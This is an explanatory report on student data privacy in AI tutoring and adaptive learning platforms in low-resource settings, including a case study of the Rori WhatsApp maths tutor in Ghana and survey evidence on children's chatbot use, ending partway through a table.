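# Student data privacy on AI learning platforms in low-resource settings

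## How learning platforms collect student data and who receives it

A personalised learning platform is software that chooses or generates each student's material based on what that student did earlier. To do this, it has to record the questions the student saw, their answers, the time each question took and the software's inferences from this data. Student data privacy concerns who may hold that record, what they may do with it and how much say the student has. These questions apply to both ordinary exercise software and AI tutors, which teach by conversation, usually through a large language model (a program trained on a lot of text to generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude).

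A low-resource setting is a school, district or country short of money, devices, connectivity, technical staff or regulatory capacity. Rich countries can have such settings too. *Who controls children’s education data?* (2022), a study of British law and practice, found that UK schools lack the expertise and resources to hold software companies to account.

### Adaptive exercises and language-model tutors

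Adaptive exercise software, the older design, sets a question, marks the answer and picks the next question from a bank. Mindspark, which Indian schools use for maths and Hindi, works this way. *Exploring AI’s Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, 2025), a World Bank case study of India and Nigeria, characterises such systems by their structured data and explicit algorithms. With a language-model tutor, the student types or speaks freely and the model generates a reply.

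*How Is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) distinguishes adaptive platforms, which tend to lead students along a path to a fixed outcome, from chatbots, which follow the student's own questions. Suppliers now often build a chatbot into an adaptive platform, so one product may do both. Many of these products used AI before chatbots were added. A 2022 UNICEF review that Adam and Lester cite found that 28 of 40 personalised learning products in low- and middle-income countries already used techniques such as machine learning or expert systems.

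An adaptive exercise collects little beyond what its designer asked for, such as the student's answer, whether it was correct and how long it took, but students can type anything into a chat box, including private information about other people. A girl who asks for help with fractions may add that she missed school because her mother was ill. The supplier (the company or organisation that provides the platform) then holds health information about someone who has never used the platform.

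### Provided, observed and inferred data

In 2014 a roundtable of privacy experts at the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, sorted personal data by origin, and *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* builds on their scheme. Provided data are what a person hands over directly, such as a name, a school year or a phone number. Observed data come from recording behaviour: answers, timing, clicks, location. Inferred data are conclusions that somebody computes about the person, such as mastery of a topic or the risk of dropping out. (The experts also had a class of "derived" data, but for a student little hangs on it, since the supplier generates both kinds from the same record.)

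An exercise answer counts as observed data even though the student typed it, because the software records it as the student works, not through a form. A chat message produces both provided data, such as what a student writes about her mother, and observed data, such as the fact that she sent it at eleven at night.

Children are most aware of the data they provide themselves. When Livingstone interviewed children about privacy, many were puzzled by the idea that their personal information is "data". Researchers at the London School of Economics also found that children are mainly aware of the information they give to people they know. Schools increasingly use learning analytics, which draw inferences about students.

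### How a learner model turns answers into an estimate

A learner model is a platform's running estimate of what a student knows, updated after each answer. A common way to build one is Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s that Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, still count among the most widely used. It treats each skill as something the student either has or lacks, and it tracks the probability that she has it. Four numbers go in:

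- L, the probability that the student has already mastered the skill
- S, the slip rate: how often a student who has the skill answers wrongly anyway
- G, the guess rate: how often a student who lacks it answers correctly
- T, the learning rate: the chance of acquiring the skill at each practice step

Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, a free software library for the method, set out the standard formulas. After a correct answer the estimate becomes

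L(correct) = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after a wrong one

L(wrong) = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)].

Then comes the learning step, which allows for the student having picked something up from the feedback:

L(next) = L(updated) + (1 − L(updated))·T.

For a student with L = 0.30, S = 0.10, G = 0.20 and T = 0.15, a correct answer gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, under the first formula, and the learning step raises that to 0.71. A wrong answer gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05, under the second, and the learning step raises that to 0.19. A single answer therefore determines whether the software rates her as probably competent or probably not. Two more correct answers after the first would raise her estimate to 0.93 and then 0.99, at which point most designers would have the software move her on.

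The estimate can be wrong about her because, in this example, a student who knows the material still slips one time in ten. The 0.05 is the share of wrong answers that come from students who already had the skill. Pradhan and colleagues point out that most existing software gives a single figure with no measure of its uncertainty, and that quite different parameter settings can fit the same answers equally well. A teacher who sees 0.19 on a screen is not shown the chance of a slip or the uncertainty in the estimate.

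The slip, guess and learning rates are usually estimated from other students' answers. Badrinath and colleagues fitted theirs to response logs from the 2009–10 school year, which were more than a decade old. For a skill called "Polynomial Factors", they got a starting mastery of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26. Old answers remain useful for building new models, so suppliers have a continuing reason not to delete them.

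Some later versions let mastery decay over time, and others use response times. Some systems have replaced the four numbers with neural networks, which Pradhan and colleagues regard as uninterpretable. That leaves a supplier with little to tell a parent who asks why the software holds a child back. The neural networks' accuracy advantage over the older method is also smaller than it first appeared. It narrowed on several datasets once researchers let the older method include forgetting.

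### Why the estimate is personal data

European law suggests that a figure like 0.19 can be personal data, even though nobody typed it into a form and a supplier might regard it as its own calculation. The relevant case began in 2010, when Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed the same open-book exam four times, asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed that the script was not personal data.

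The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), holding that both the candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were information relating to him. It reasoned that personal data include opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided the information is linked to a particular person by its content, purpose or effect.

A mastery estimate meets all three criteria. Its content is a judgement of what one student knows, its purpose is to pick her next exercise, and it may affect which group her teacher puts her in. It doesn't matter that she never supplied the estimate, because Nowak did not supply the examiner's comments either. The Court was considering a human examiner, so extending its reasoning to software is an inference, though a small one. Replacing her name with a number makes no difference, because Nowak's script carried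 an identification number that the institute could match to him.

Under EU law, a person can in principle see the profile a platform has inferred about them. According to Bird & Bird's *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines*, a law firm's note on guidance from Europe's data protection regulators, the separate right to move data to a competing service covers observed data, such as activity logs, but not inferred profiles. A student who changes platform could therefore take her answers with her and still have to start from zero in the new supplier's learner model.

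### The path of one message

Suppose the girl with the fractions question is thirteen and writes from her mother's phone. The table shows where her message goes when she uses a typical AI tutor. Details vary between products, and if the tutor works inside a messaging app such as WhatsApp, her message also passes through the messaging company.

| Stop | What is there | Who can read it | How long it may stay |
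|---|---|---|---|
| Handset | The conversation, plus any work waiting to upload | Anyone holding the unlocked phone or tablet | Until someone deletes it |
| Supplier's server | The message, her account, her history, the learner model | The supplier's authorised staff and, depending on the set-up, its hosting company | As long as the supplier's contract or policy allows, if either sets a limit |
| Prompt | The new message joined to instructions and part of her history | Normally no person, only software | Seconds, unless the supplier logs a copy |
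| Model provider | The prompt and the model's reply | Automated filters, and staff where the terms permit | As long as the provider's terms with the supplier allow |
| Logs and backups | Copies of text, times, device details, errors | The supplier's engineers | Until a deletion schedule reaches them |
| Analytics | Records of use, sometimes text | The supplier's product team, and an outside company if the app contains a tracker (code that sends data about users elsewhere) | Under the supplier's policy or the outside company's own terms |
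| Dashboard | Scores, mastery estimates, attendance, sometimes transcripts | Teachers, school heads, ministry officials | As long as the school or ministry keeps its records |

A language model usually retains nothing between requests, so the supplier's server has to rebuild the context each time. The server combines its teaching instructions, the student's recent messages, her new message and perhaps her school year and weak topics into a single prompt, then sends it to the model. It therefore sends her remark about her mother again with each later question, until the remark is no longer among the recent messages it includes.

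That block often goes to another company. Adam and Lester note that Rori, a maths tutor, runs on Anthropic's Claude, and that Khanmigo, the non-profit Khan Academy's tutor, runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. A supplier can remove names and account numbers before sending the block, but free text is harder to clean. Century, a supplier of adaptive software, states in its *Privacy Policy Update May 2026* (2026) that it passes no personally identifiable information through language models. For students' written work, though, it relies on an on-screen reminder and makes the school responsible for keeping such information out.

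Some products process student data on the device instead of sending it to the cloud. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha describe language models from the Indian non-profit EkStep Foundation that, at 40 to 50 megabytes, are small enough to run on a basic device without a cloud connection. These models suit narrow tasks such as checking reading fluency, but not open conversation.

The best evidence on how long platforms keep student data comes from Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited 28 suppliers of school software during 2024 and 2025 and published its findings in *Edtech examined* (2026). Many suppliers had set no specific retention period for children's data, according to the law firm Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*. The technology news site DIGIT reports that others set a period schools could not change, or anonymised the data and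 kept them instead of deleting them. Some subcontractors' terms let them keep children's data to train AI, and some suppliers learned of this only during the audit, according to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*. Schools cannot tell parents about these terms if the supplier has not read them.

Student data can end up on a large government dashboard. In the Indian state of Gujarat, school systems send attendance and midday-meal records in real time to a state-run command-and-control centre called Vidya Samiksha Kendra. Officials can use these records to set policy.

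### Controllers and processors

Data protection law assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor handles them on the controller's instructions. When a school hires a supplier to run maths exercises, the school is normally the controller and the supplier its processor. If the supplier then decides to use the same answers to develop a new product, it becomes a controller for that use. The supplier's role can affect how long it keeps data. Century, for example, deletes data it holds as a processor six months after a subscription ends, but keeps data it holds as a controller for six years.

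*A step towards clarity*, a commentary on the ICO's guidance, welcomes the regulator's position that a supplier's role depends on evidence of who actually controls the processing. The label in the contract therefore does not settle whether the supplier is a controller or a processor. *Updated Guidance for Edtech Providers*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that a supplier that offers its app directly to children through an app store is likely to be a controller from the start.

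Freeths reports that almost 70% of the audited suppliers had not recognised that they were also controllers for some extra activity, such as analytics, product development or AI training. A controller must establish a lawful basis for using personal data and tell people about that use. A company that believes it is only a processor will do neither, and will probably refer a student's questions to her school, which may not know about the extra use.

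### Breach and misuse

A breach is unauthorised access to personal data, or unauthorised disclosure of them, such as through a stolen password or a database open to the internet. Misuse means using student data for purposes such as advertising, rather than for the education they were collected for. It can happen even when everyone who handles the data has a valid login.

Data breaches are easier to discover than misuse. Many laws require organisations to report serious breaches, and stolen files often surface. Misuse involves no break-in, and the people who know about it are mostly those doing it. The British audits found something close to misuse. *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*, published in Schools Week, reports that companies had used children's data for product development and AI training, many without mentioning it in their contracts with schools. One sold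 anonymised profiles for education research. Nearly three quarters could not show that their additional use of the data was fair. This does not prove that the use was unlawful, and the ICO said it had received no evidence of actual harm to children, according to Government Technology. The audits also found that 70% of the companies either failed to document breaches or followed incorrect procedures.

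The companies volunteered for these audits, so the rest of the market probably doesn't handle student data more carefully. The audits also required a regulator with enough staff to examine 28 firms one by one.

### Use and shortages in low- and middle-income countries

AI learning platforms already reach very many students in poorer countries, although nobody has a reliable total. Doubtnut, an Indian app that answers homework questions, handles 200 million queries a month. SwiftChat, from the Indian company ConveGenius, operates in 21 states and reaches 150 million learners and teachers, though that count probably includes schools that use it only for attendance or meals. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha took both figures from interviews and statistics shared by companies, not all of which they could verify. In Kenya, the EIDU platform has reached hundreds of thousands of learners on low-cost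 Android devices, according to Adam and Lester. India's national school platform, DIKSHA, also offers adaptive courses.

Governments have a reason to buy adaptive learning software. More than 1,000 schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh use ConveGenius's adaptive maths software, which costs about $20 per student a year. In a randomised trial cited by Adam and Lester, students who had the software for about 17 months scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than the control group, which the researchers equate to nearly two extra years of learning.

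The use of general chatbots is harder to measure because students start using them without asking anyone. According to a 2024 estimate quoted by Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, middle-income countries generate more than half of the traffic to generative AI websites, but most developing countries have no surveys of classroom use like those in the United States. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha's own interviews leaned towards cities, where access is best.

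In the same interviews, nearly every Nigerian participant raised unreliable electricity, and many schools lack basic computers. Suppliers respond with tools that work offline and upload data when a connection is available, so a student's record may stay for days on a device that other people also use. Many Nigerian developers built their products on free computing credits from companies such as Google and Microsoft, and some fear what will happen when the credits run out. A small firm that relies on these credits has little power to negotiate how long its model provider keeps a child's messages.

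In both India and Nigeria, people outside government stressed that no guidelines limit what AI tools may collect from students or how long suppliers may keep it. Some Indian states include data clauses in their contracts, but enforcement is uneven. EkStep described an arrangement in which the state owns the data and the technology company handles only the algorithms. This would make the state the data controller, as long as the company doesn't use students' answers for anything else. Nigeria modelled its data protection approach on European standards but has not fully implemented it, particularly in schools.

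## A mathematics tutor on WhatsApp in Ghana

Rori is a free maths tutor that students message on WhatsApp. Its supplier is Rising Academies, which was founded in Sierra Leone in 2014 and now works with about 1,000 schools across Africa. Rori covers upper primary and junior high school in more than 500 short lessons. Students read a brief explanation and type answers to practice questions. If they struggle, they get a hint and then a worked solution. Rising Academies writes the lessons in advance, while a language model interprets free-form answers and handles some of the conversation.

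### Why WhatsApp

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20% of people in West Africa have a home computer and a robust internet connection, while about 90% own a mobile phone and live within 3G coverage. Owen Henkel, who is also a product manager at Rising Academies, says in Anthropic's *Rising Academies’ chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students across Sub-Saharan Africa with Claude* that people often buy mobile data in small amounts, perhaps a gigabyte for a dollar, and that text uses far less of it than video. He adds that many can't use app stores because they have no credit card or bank account. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), which describes a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, notes that WhatsApp works better than a website on a poor network because a website needs a steadier connection.

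Henkel and colleagues estimated Rori's marginal cost at about $5 per student a year. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), the company resumed charging businesses on 1 October 2026 for each "service" message, the category that covers ordinary chat replies. A tutor sends many of these, so the cost per student has probably risen since that estimate.

### The trial in eleven schools

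Between February and August 2023, Henkel and colleagues tested Rori in 11 of Rising Academies' schools in Ghana, randomly assigning five schools to use it and six to continue as before. Students in the five schools used Rori for two 30-minute study periods a week, on top of their normal maths lessons. A total of 637 students in grades 3 to 8 took a 35-question test at the start, and 477 took it again at the end. Students with Rori gained 5.13 points on average, compared with 2.12 for the others. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to roughly an extra year of schooling.

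The researchers call the study preliminary. A quarter of the students missed the second test, mainly because of irregular attendance, and these students had started with lower scores. The significance test treats the 477 students as independent, although the researchers randomised whole schools, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) implies. All the schools belonged to Rori's supplier, which also employed one of the researchers.

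A later pilot tried to address that last problem. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024) describes a plan to use Rori from February to May 2025 with about 2,531 students in 17 schools, five of them government schools, without the frequent monitoring visits of the first trial. The entry predates the pilot and has no results. In *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*, the research network J-PAL says the pilot showed that the approach is feasible, but gives no effect size. J-PAL is supporting a full trial with 45 schools and an expected 8,100 students. The 2024 result is still the main evidence that Rori works.

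Estimates of Rori's reach vary. Rising Academies reported over 90,000 children around its tenth anniversary in 2024, and Anthropic's undated case study gives more than 150,000. *AI Doesn’t Need Perfect Classrooms* (Chukura, 2026) gives "more than forty thousand", but links to a Rising Academies news item that appears to date from 2023. None of these figures measures how many children use Rori regularly.

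### Who receives a student's messages

Rising Academies has the phone number of each account that writes to Rori, because businesses on WhatsApp normally use the number to reply. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has the number too. UW–Madison's *Important Information about WhatsApp and Privacy*, a university notice, lists what else WhatsApp collects: the user's general location, how she uses the app and, depending on the phone's settings, possibly her address book. WhatsApp shares some of this with Meta, which may use it to target advertising. Meta could therefore learn, without reading any of the lessons, that a phone contacts a maths tutor most afternoons.

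Since 15 January 2026, WhatsApp's business terms have barred AI companies from offering general-purpose chatbots on the platform, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. Rori only teaches maths, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. *AI Changes to WhatsApp terms*, a summary by the vendor GREEN-API, describes a rule that matters more for privacy, which bars businesses from using data obtained through WhatsApp's business interface to train third-party AI models. This rule limits what Rising Academies and its model provider may do with a child's answers, but it doesn't restrict Meta's own use of metadata.

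*Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) gives the fullest account of Rori's own records. Levonian and Henkel added an opening chat that used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to encourage students to believe that ability grows with practice. The chat prompted students to name something they had learned to do well and a maths topic they found hard. Software checked every message against a list of swear words and then sent it to OpenAI's moderation service, which scored it for harassment, sexual content, self-harm and similar risks. Staff could review the newest and riskiest conversations on a dashboard, and an email alerted an internal team when a message scored as high risk.

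Levonian and Henkel analysed 126,278 messages from the chat's first eleven weeks of public use, when 8,168 students tried it outside school. The filter flagged fewer than 8 messages in 10,000. It rated one message as high risk, which the team judged a false alarm. The researchers investigated the 27 conversations with flagged messages and another 48 that had come close to the threshold, so staff probably read only a small share of the chats closely, though they could have read the rest. The paper describes the safety system in detail, but not how students or parents agreed to the analysis or when the messages would be deleted.

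Some of this access protects children. After a high-risk message, Rori ended the conversation and warned the student that a real person "might try to contact you to check on you." Staff need both the message and a way to reach the student to do that, so a supplier that kept no logs or phone numbers could not follow up if a child disclosed abuse.

Rori now uses Claude instead of GPT-3.5. In its case study, Anthropic says Claude interprets students' open-ended answers, handles off-topic questions and runs the conversations about mindset. Claude doesn't need students' phone numbers for any of this, but neither company has made clear whether Rising Academies removes them before sending messages to Claude, or how long Anthropic keeps the text.

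Researchers also hold student records. For the 2023 trial, they had each student's test scores, age and gender. For the 2025 pilot, they planned to add usage figures for each phone and, according to the *Pre-analysis plan for AEA Registry (03.12.2024)* (2024), detailed data on how households use mobile phones for schoolwork. They wanted the household data to check whether children in the comparison classes were using Rori through a sibling. This is a sound scientific reason, but it extends data collection to family members who had not signed up to use the tutor.

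### Missing notices

The paper on the 2023 trial has no statement about ethics approval, consent or data handling. Short papers often leave out ethics approval, so the researchers may well have had it. The pilot's documents name the ethics board that approved it in October 2024, at Ghana's Noguchi Memorial Institute for Medical Research, but don't describe how parents and children would give consent.

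Families using Rori at home have less information about its privacy practices. Rising Academies' *About Rori* invites students to use the tutor on any smartphone, in or out of school, but does not explain what Rori records or who can read it. A web search turns up no separate privacy notice. One may exist, perhaps inside the chat, but a parent would struggle to find it before handing over a phone.

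Ghana has had a Data Protection Act since 2012. GIS, a school in Ghana, says in its data policy that the Act requires it to tell people why it collects data, how it stores them, how long it keeps them and what rights people have. Rising Academies could put the same four points in Rori's first message.

Other non-profits publish privacy notices for their chatbots. IRC's *Alma Privacy Policy* (2025) covers a chatbot that helps people find humanitarian assistance, partly through WhatsApp. It restricts the logs to authorised staff and contractors, prohibits third-party trackers, and warns that messages may include health information or data from someone known to be a child. Students might not understand such a notice, but without one even a well-informed parent has to guess how the service handles their child's data.

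### When several children share a phone

WhatsApp identifies an account by its phone number, but more than one child may use the same number. In the 2025 pilot, schools were to keep the phones in locked cages and hand them out for supervised sessions. At home, siblings may take turns using their mother's phone. In an April 2025 interview, *5 Questions With The Developers Of The Math Chatbot Rori* (Fischer, 2025), Hannah Horne-Robinson of the Rori team said they still had to work out how to let many students use the same phone.

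If a tutor keeps one learner model per phone number, the answers of children who share a phone merge. Suppose it uses the Bayesian formulas and settings from the earlier worked example, and a girl answers three questions correctly. The estimate for that skill rises from 0.30 to 0.99. Her younger brother, who has never studied the topic, then gets a question wrong on the same phone. The estimate falls only to 0.91, because the model treats his mistake as a probable slip. Two more wrong answers lower it to 0.63 and then back to 0.30. By then he has been working on exercises chosen for his sister, and her record includes his mistakes. If she asked for a copy of her data, Rising Academies could not easily separate her answers from his.

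The chat stays on the phone, where anyone who borrows it can read past lessons. For most maths exercises, the worst result is some teasing. The risk is more serious if a child has written about violence at home, because the person she wrote about may own the phone. He could read her message and Rori's warning that someone might get in touch, and he might answer if staff then called the number.

A phone number can also pass to someone else if a family sells a SIM card or the network reissues a lapsed number. The new holder can then message Rori, which may continue the previous child's lessons unless Rising Academies has deleted or reset the old record. The SIM does not carry the old messages, which WhatsApp stores on the handset or in a backup, but Rori's server still links them to the number. A follow-up call about one of those messages would therefore reach the new holder.

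Consent is unclear for the same reason. The phone's owner accepted WhatsApp's terms, perhaps years ago, without a maths tutor in mind. That owner may be an uncle or a neighbour with no authority to decide for the child. Students who took both tests in the 2023 trial were 12 years old on average, so a parent would normally have to agree on their behalf. Rori has no obvious way to check from a phone number whether a parent has agreed.

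Rising Academies could reduce several of these problems by asking at the start of each session which child is using the phone, and keeping a separate record for each child under a nickname and a short PIN. It could also delete records after a few months without use. But young children forget PINs, and every extra step takes time from a half-hour lesson.

Henkel told Anthropic that he would like to see group chats in which several students talk to Rori together. Students might learn well that way, but each child's mistakes would be on the phones of everyone in the group.

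### The case for a tutor that knows little

Despite these gaps, Rori's design has a privacy advantage over a typical school platform because it can teach without a student's name, date of birth or school record. *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering* (2023) includes a prompt that describes the student only as a 13-year-old in grade 8 or 9 who lives in Ghana. Those details are enough to set the tone and level of an explanation. To choose the next exercise, the tutor also needs the student's recent answers, which it can store under any code that stays the same between sessions.

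Someone who stole such records would get phone numbers, maths answers and whatever children had volunteered in the chat. That is much less useful for fraud or stalking than a school database of names, addresses and parents' details. But a phone number still identifies its owner to anyone who has it in their contacts.

Shared school phones can even help protect students' privacy. If thirty students take turns on a school handset, Meta sees one busy account at one location and learns almost nothing about any one of them. Sharing also spoils the tutor's model of each learner, but a nickname and PIN held only by Rising Academies would fix this with little loss of privacy. At home the protection from sharing mostly disappears, because the number belongs to the family.

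### Offline and on-device tutors

Some suppliers avoid both the messaging company and the cloud. Chukura describes Juza AI, a Kenyan "AI in a box" that runs a tutor on a low-power computer in the classroom, and GlobeDock Academy, an offline-first platform in Ethiopia that reaches more than 200,000 secondary students. The Wheeler Institute's *The Edge of Equity*, a blog post by a business-school student, presents this approach as built-in privacy, on the grounds that no data leave the device.

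With a tutor that runs fully on the device, Meta doesn't learn when a child studies, no outside model provider receives her words, and she doesn't need a phone number. These large gains last as long as the device never sends its records anywhere. But most suppliers and education ministries want to see results, so the records usually leave the device eventually. GlobeDock synchronises partly through SD cards where the network is too weak. Unless the supplier encrypts the cards, anyone who finds a lost one can read what is on it.

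The risks inside the classroom or home remain. A stolen tablet may hold a whole class's work, and siblings can read each other's answers or overwrite each other's progress. A device that rarely connects to the internet gets security fixes late. Small models are also weak at open conversation. Somebody has to buy the hardware, whereas Rori runs on phones many families already own.

An offline tutor also makes it harder for anyone to act when a child discloses abuse. If she writes that someone is hurting her, the message stays on the device until it next synchronises or an adult looks through it. A supplier could program the tutor to give her a helpline number or suggest that she speak to a teacher she trusts, but she would have to contact them herself.

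## Students with limited digital skills using general chatbots

Many students in low- and middle-income countries use consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini rather than a purpose-built tutor like Rori. A student opens an account, or borrows a relative's, and asks for help with homework. No school has a contract with the supplier, so no teacher checks what the student writes and no head teacher can insist that the supplier delete a class's records. The supplier is the data controller, and the student or her family has to make any complaint.

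Students with limited digital literacy seem likely to run greater privacy risks with general chatbots. Digital literacy is the ability to use digital services and to understand and control what they do with one's information. It includes knowing what a chatbot collects, reading its privacy notice, changing its settings, judging what to type, spotting fraud and getting data deleted. Researchers have studied some of these abilities far more than others, and have seldom studied any of them in poor countries.

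### How common informal use is

*Learners in the Age of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), a trend report for the research partnership EdTech Hub, describes chatbot use among high-school-age children in low- and middle-income countries as "widespread and growing". Weatherall thinks that current data probably underestimate this use and that much of it happens without parents' knowledge. He gives no prevalence figure of his own. He used horizon scanning, a method that looks for early signs of change but can't measure how common they are. Software screened about 1.2 million records, and reviewers narrowed these down to 2,250 "signals". In one case, education entrepreneurs told a roundtable they were surprised that high school students in rural Bangalore were already doing homework with ChatGPT. One of his sources, UNICEF's *Children’s perspectives on their best interests and AI*, draws on consultations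 in which AI wasn't the main subject.

UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) draws on household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of ten countries, including Pakistan, Jordan, Colombia and Brazil. On average, 38% had used AI at least once, with national figures from 18% to 50%. Of those users, 60% had used it for homework, which UNICEF estimates at 13 million children.

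Brazil's own figures are higher. Cetic.br's *TIC Kids Online Brazil* (2025) surveyed 2,370 children aged 9 to 17 between March and September 2025. Of those who used the internet, 65% used generative AI, and 59% used it for school research or study. The share using it for school research or study was 37% among 9- and 10-year-olds and 68% among 15- to 17-year-olds.

These surveys could understate or overstate chatbot use. UNICEF's fieldwork ended in early 2025, and use has probably grown since. Its question gave examples such as ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI, so a child who uses an assistant inside some other app may have answered no. Shared and occasional use is also easy to miss, a problem that Weatherall compares to early attempts to count mobile phone users. However, "at least once" includes children who tried ChatGPT only briefly, and the percentages leave out children who are offline.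 Leaving them out makes little difference in Brazil, where 92% of the age group uses the internet, but a large one in a country where most children are offline.

### Knowing what a chatbot collects

The most relevant evidence comes from interviews with children in Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand. LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025) reports that they had a limited understanding of how companies collect their data or how AI systems work. Many didn't know they had a right to privacy, and few had guidance from adults. Researchers interviewed 15 children aged 13 to 17 in each country, all of whom already used generative AI, according to Digital Futures for Children, the LSE centre that ran the project. These 60 interviews can show what confuses children, but not how common the confusion is among students or whether those with weaker digital skills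 understand less.

Children notice some kinds of data collection because they see the adverts that result. In the Brazilian survey, 65% of internet users aged 11 to 17 agreed that talking about or searching for a product brings them more advertising for it. A student has no similar way to find out that a company has trained a model on her conversation, because the training has no visible effect.

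Students in rich countries don't clearly do better. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 essays on AI and learning by International Baccalaureate students in Switzerland, whose median age was 17. When the students raised ethics, they wrote about authorship and academic integrity, not privacy or data, though the essay question, which asked whether AI changes what it means to learn, hardly invited them to discuss privacy. The news agency Lusa (2026) reports that a survey in Portugal found that children's confidence in their digital skills exceeded their understanding of algorithms and of how social media companies make money.

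### Reading notices and changing settings

A privacy notice is difficult for a fourteen-year-old to read even in her first language. If she learned English at school and is reading on a small screen with prepaid data, she will probably give up sooner. This is a reasonable guess, but a search found no study that tested how well students in poorer countries understood a chatbot's privacy notice. Language barriers came up in the LSE interviews, but as an obstacle to using AI in general.

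The evidence on privacy settings is a little better. UNICEF's *Childhood in a Digital World* reports that children who regularly use social media are up to twice as likely to be able to change their privacy settings. Children whose parents restrict their internet use tend to have lower skills. Children apparently learn to use these controls by spending time online, which puts a student who borrows a phone for an hour a day at a disadvantage. But children who know how to change a setting may not do it, and skill with social media settings may not carry over to chatbots.

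In late 2025, OpenAI's terms let people use ChatGPT from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until 18, while Anthropic required Claude users to be at least 18. On ordinary personal accounts, OpenAI could train its models on conversations unless the user switched this off. Anthropic asked users to choose, but permission for training was switched on by default, and agreeing extended the retention period to five years. Companies often revise their terms, so these details may have changed. A child who borrows an adult's account gets that adult's settings, and the company may have no reason to think the user is a child.

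OpenAI has since released ChatGPT for Teens, which lets parents link their account to their child's. Gibson (2026) reports in *Overhaul needed as risky AI meets SA's curriculum* that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, judged it an "unacceptable risk". The non-profit's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on newly created linked accounts without triggering a parent alert. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes such gaps. OpenAI disputes parts of the testing method.

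Even if the alerts worked, they would reach only parents who know the account exists and can link to it. In UNICEF's ten countries, only 12% of parents or caregivers had ever used AI. Alerts also reveal to parents what the child wrote, which protects some children and endangers others, depending on who is at home.

### Telling a chatbot about family, health or identity

Some children confide in chatbots. In UNICEF's surveys, 11% of the children who used AI had sought advice about things that worried them, and in one country 21% had. In Brazil, 10% of internet users aged 9 to 17 talked to generative AI about personal issues or emotions, rising to 12% among those aged 15 to 17. Interviewers questioned the Brazilian children in person and also questioned parents or guardians, so some children probably did not report it.

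Neither survey recorded what the children wrote, such as a diagnosis, a relative's name or an immigration problem. They also didn't link disclosure to digital skill. UNICEF cites an Italian study in which over 40% of teenagers aged 15 to 19 asked AI for help when they were sad, anxious or making important decisions. The ages and questions differ too much for a fair comparison, but the Italian figure suggests that poor digital literacy is probably not the main cause, since children in richer countries would presumably confide less if it were. A girl with nobody else to ask may understand the risk and still decide the advice is worth it.

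Students with limited digital skills are probably more likely to disclose personal information by accident. A student who photographs a worksheet may include her name and school in the picture, and one who pastes in a letter from a clinic may not think to remove the address. Both could get the same help without those details. A short reminder beside the upload button might prevent some of these mistakes, but only if students read and follow it.

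### Fraud, deletion and complaints

If conversations or account details leak, a stranger may learn a student's name, her school and the exam she is worried about. He could then offer her a fake scholarship that requires a small fee. The important skill here is recognising that a message can contain accurate personal details and still be false.

UNICEF found that 34% of children and 40% of parents were concerned about people using AI to scam or trick others. It did not ask whether children could recognize a scam, and their level of worry may not match their ability to spot one. Measuring this ability would require showing students real and fake messages, some containing leaked details, and counting their mistakes. A search found no such study of students in poorer countries.

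Evidence on deletion and complaints is just as thin. The LSE interviews suggest that many children don't know their rights, which would make them unlikely to ask for deletion. Amnesty International Kenya's *Quarter 1 Newsletter 2026* (2026) describes many people as only beginning to understand their data rights, but this is a campaign group's impression from its own events, not a survey. Nobody seems to have tracked students' deletion requests to see how many succeed.

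A student who wants a chatbot conversation deleted has to find the right form, prove that the account is hers and possibly involve a parent who has never used a chatbot. Her request could fail at any of these steps. Digital literacy would help her with the form, but deleting a conversation doesn't undo any training that has already used it.

### Which learning data students accept

When a researcher names the kinds of data in plain words, students turn out to have fairly precise preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three public secondary schools in China. They asked about "process-aware" AI tutors, which watch how a student works through a problem and use this to decide when to step in. Teachers passed on the invitations, and the survey was voluntary and anonymous. The students could tick every kind of data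 they were willing to let such a tutor use:

| Data | Share willing | What a tutor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% | Find where the working went wrong |
| Frequent types of mistake | 73.0% | Choose what to explain or practise next |
| Time spent stuck | 55.2% | Decide when to offer a hint |
| Whether attention is focused | 34.8% | Notice that the student has drifted off |
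| None of these | 8.5% | |

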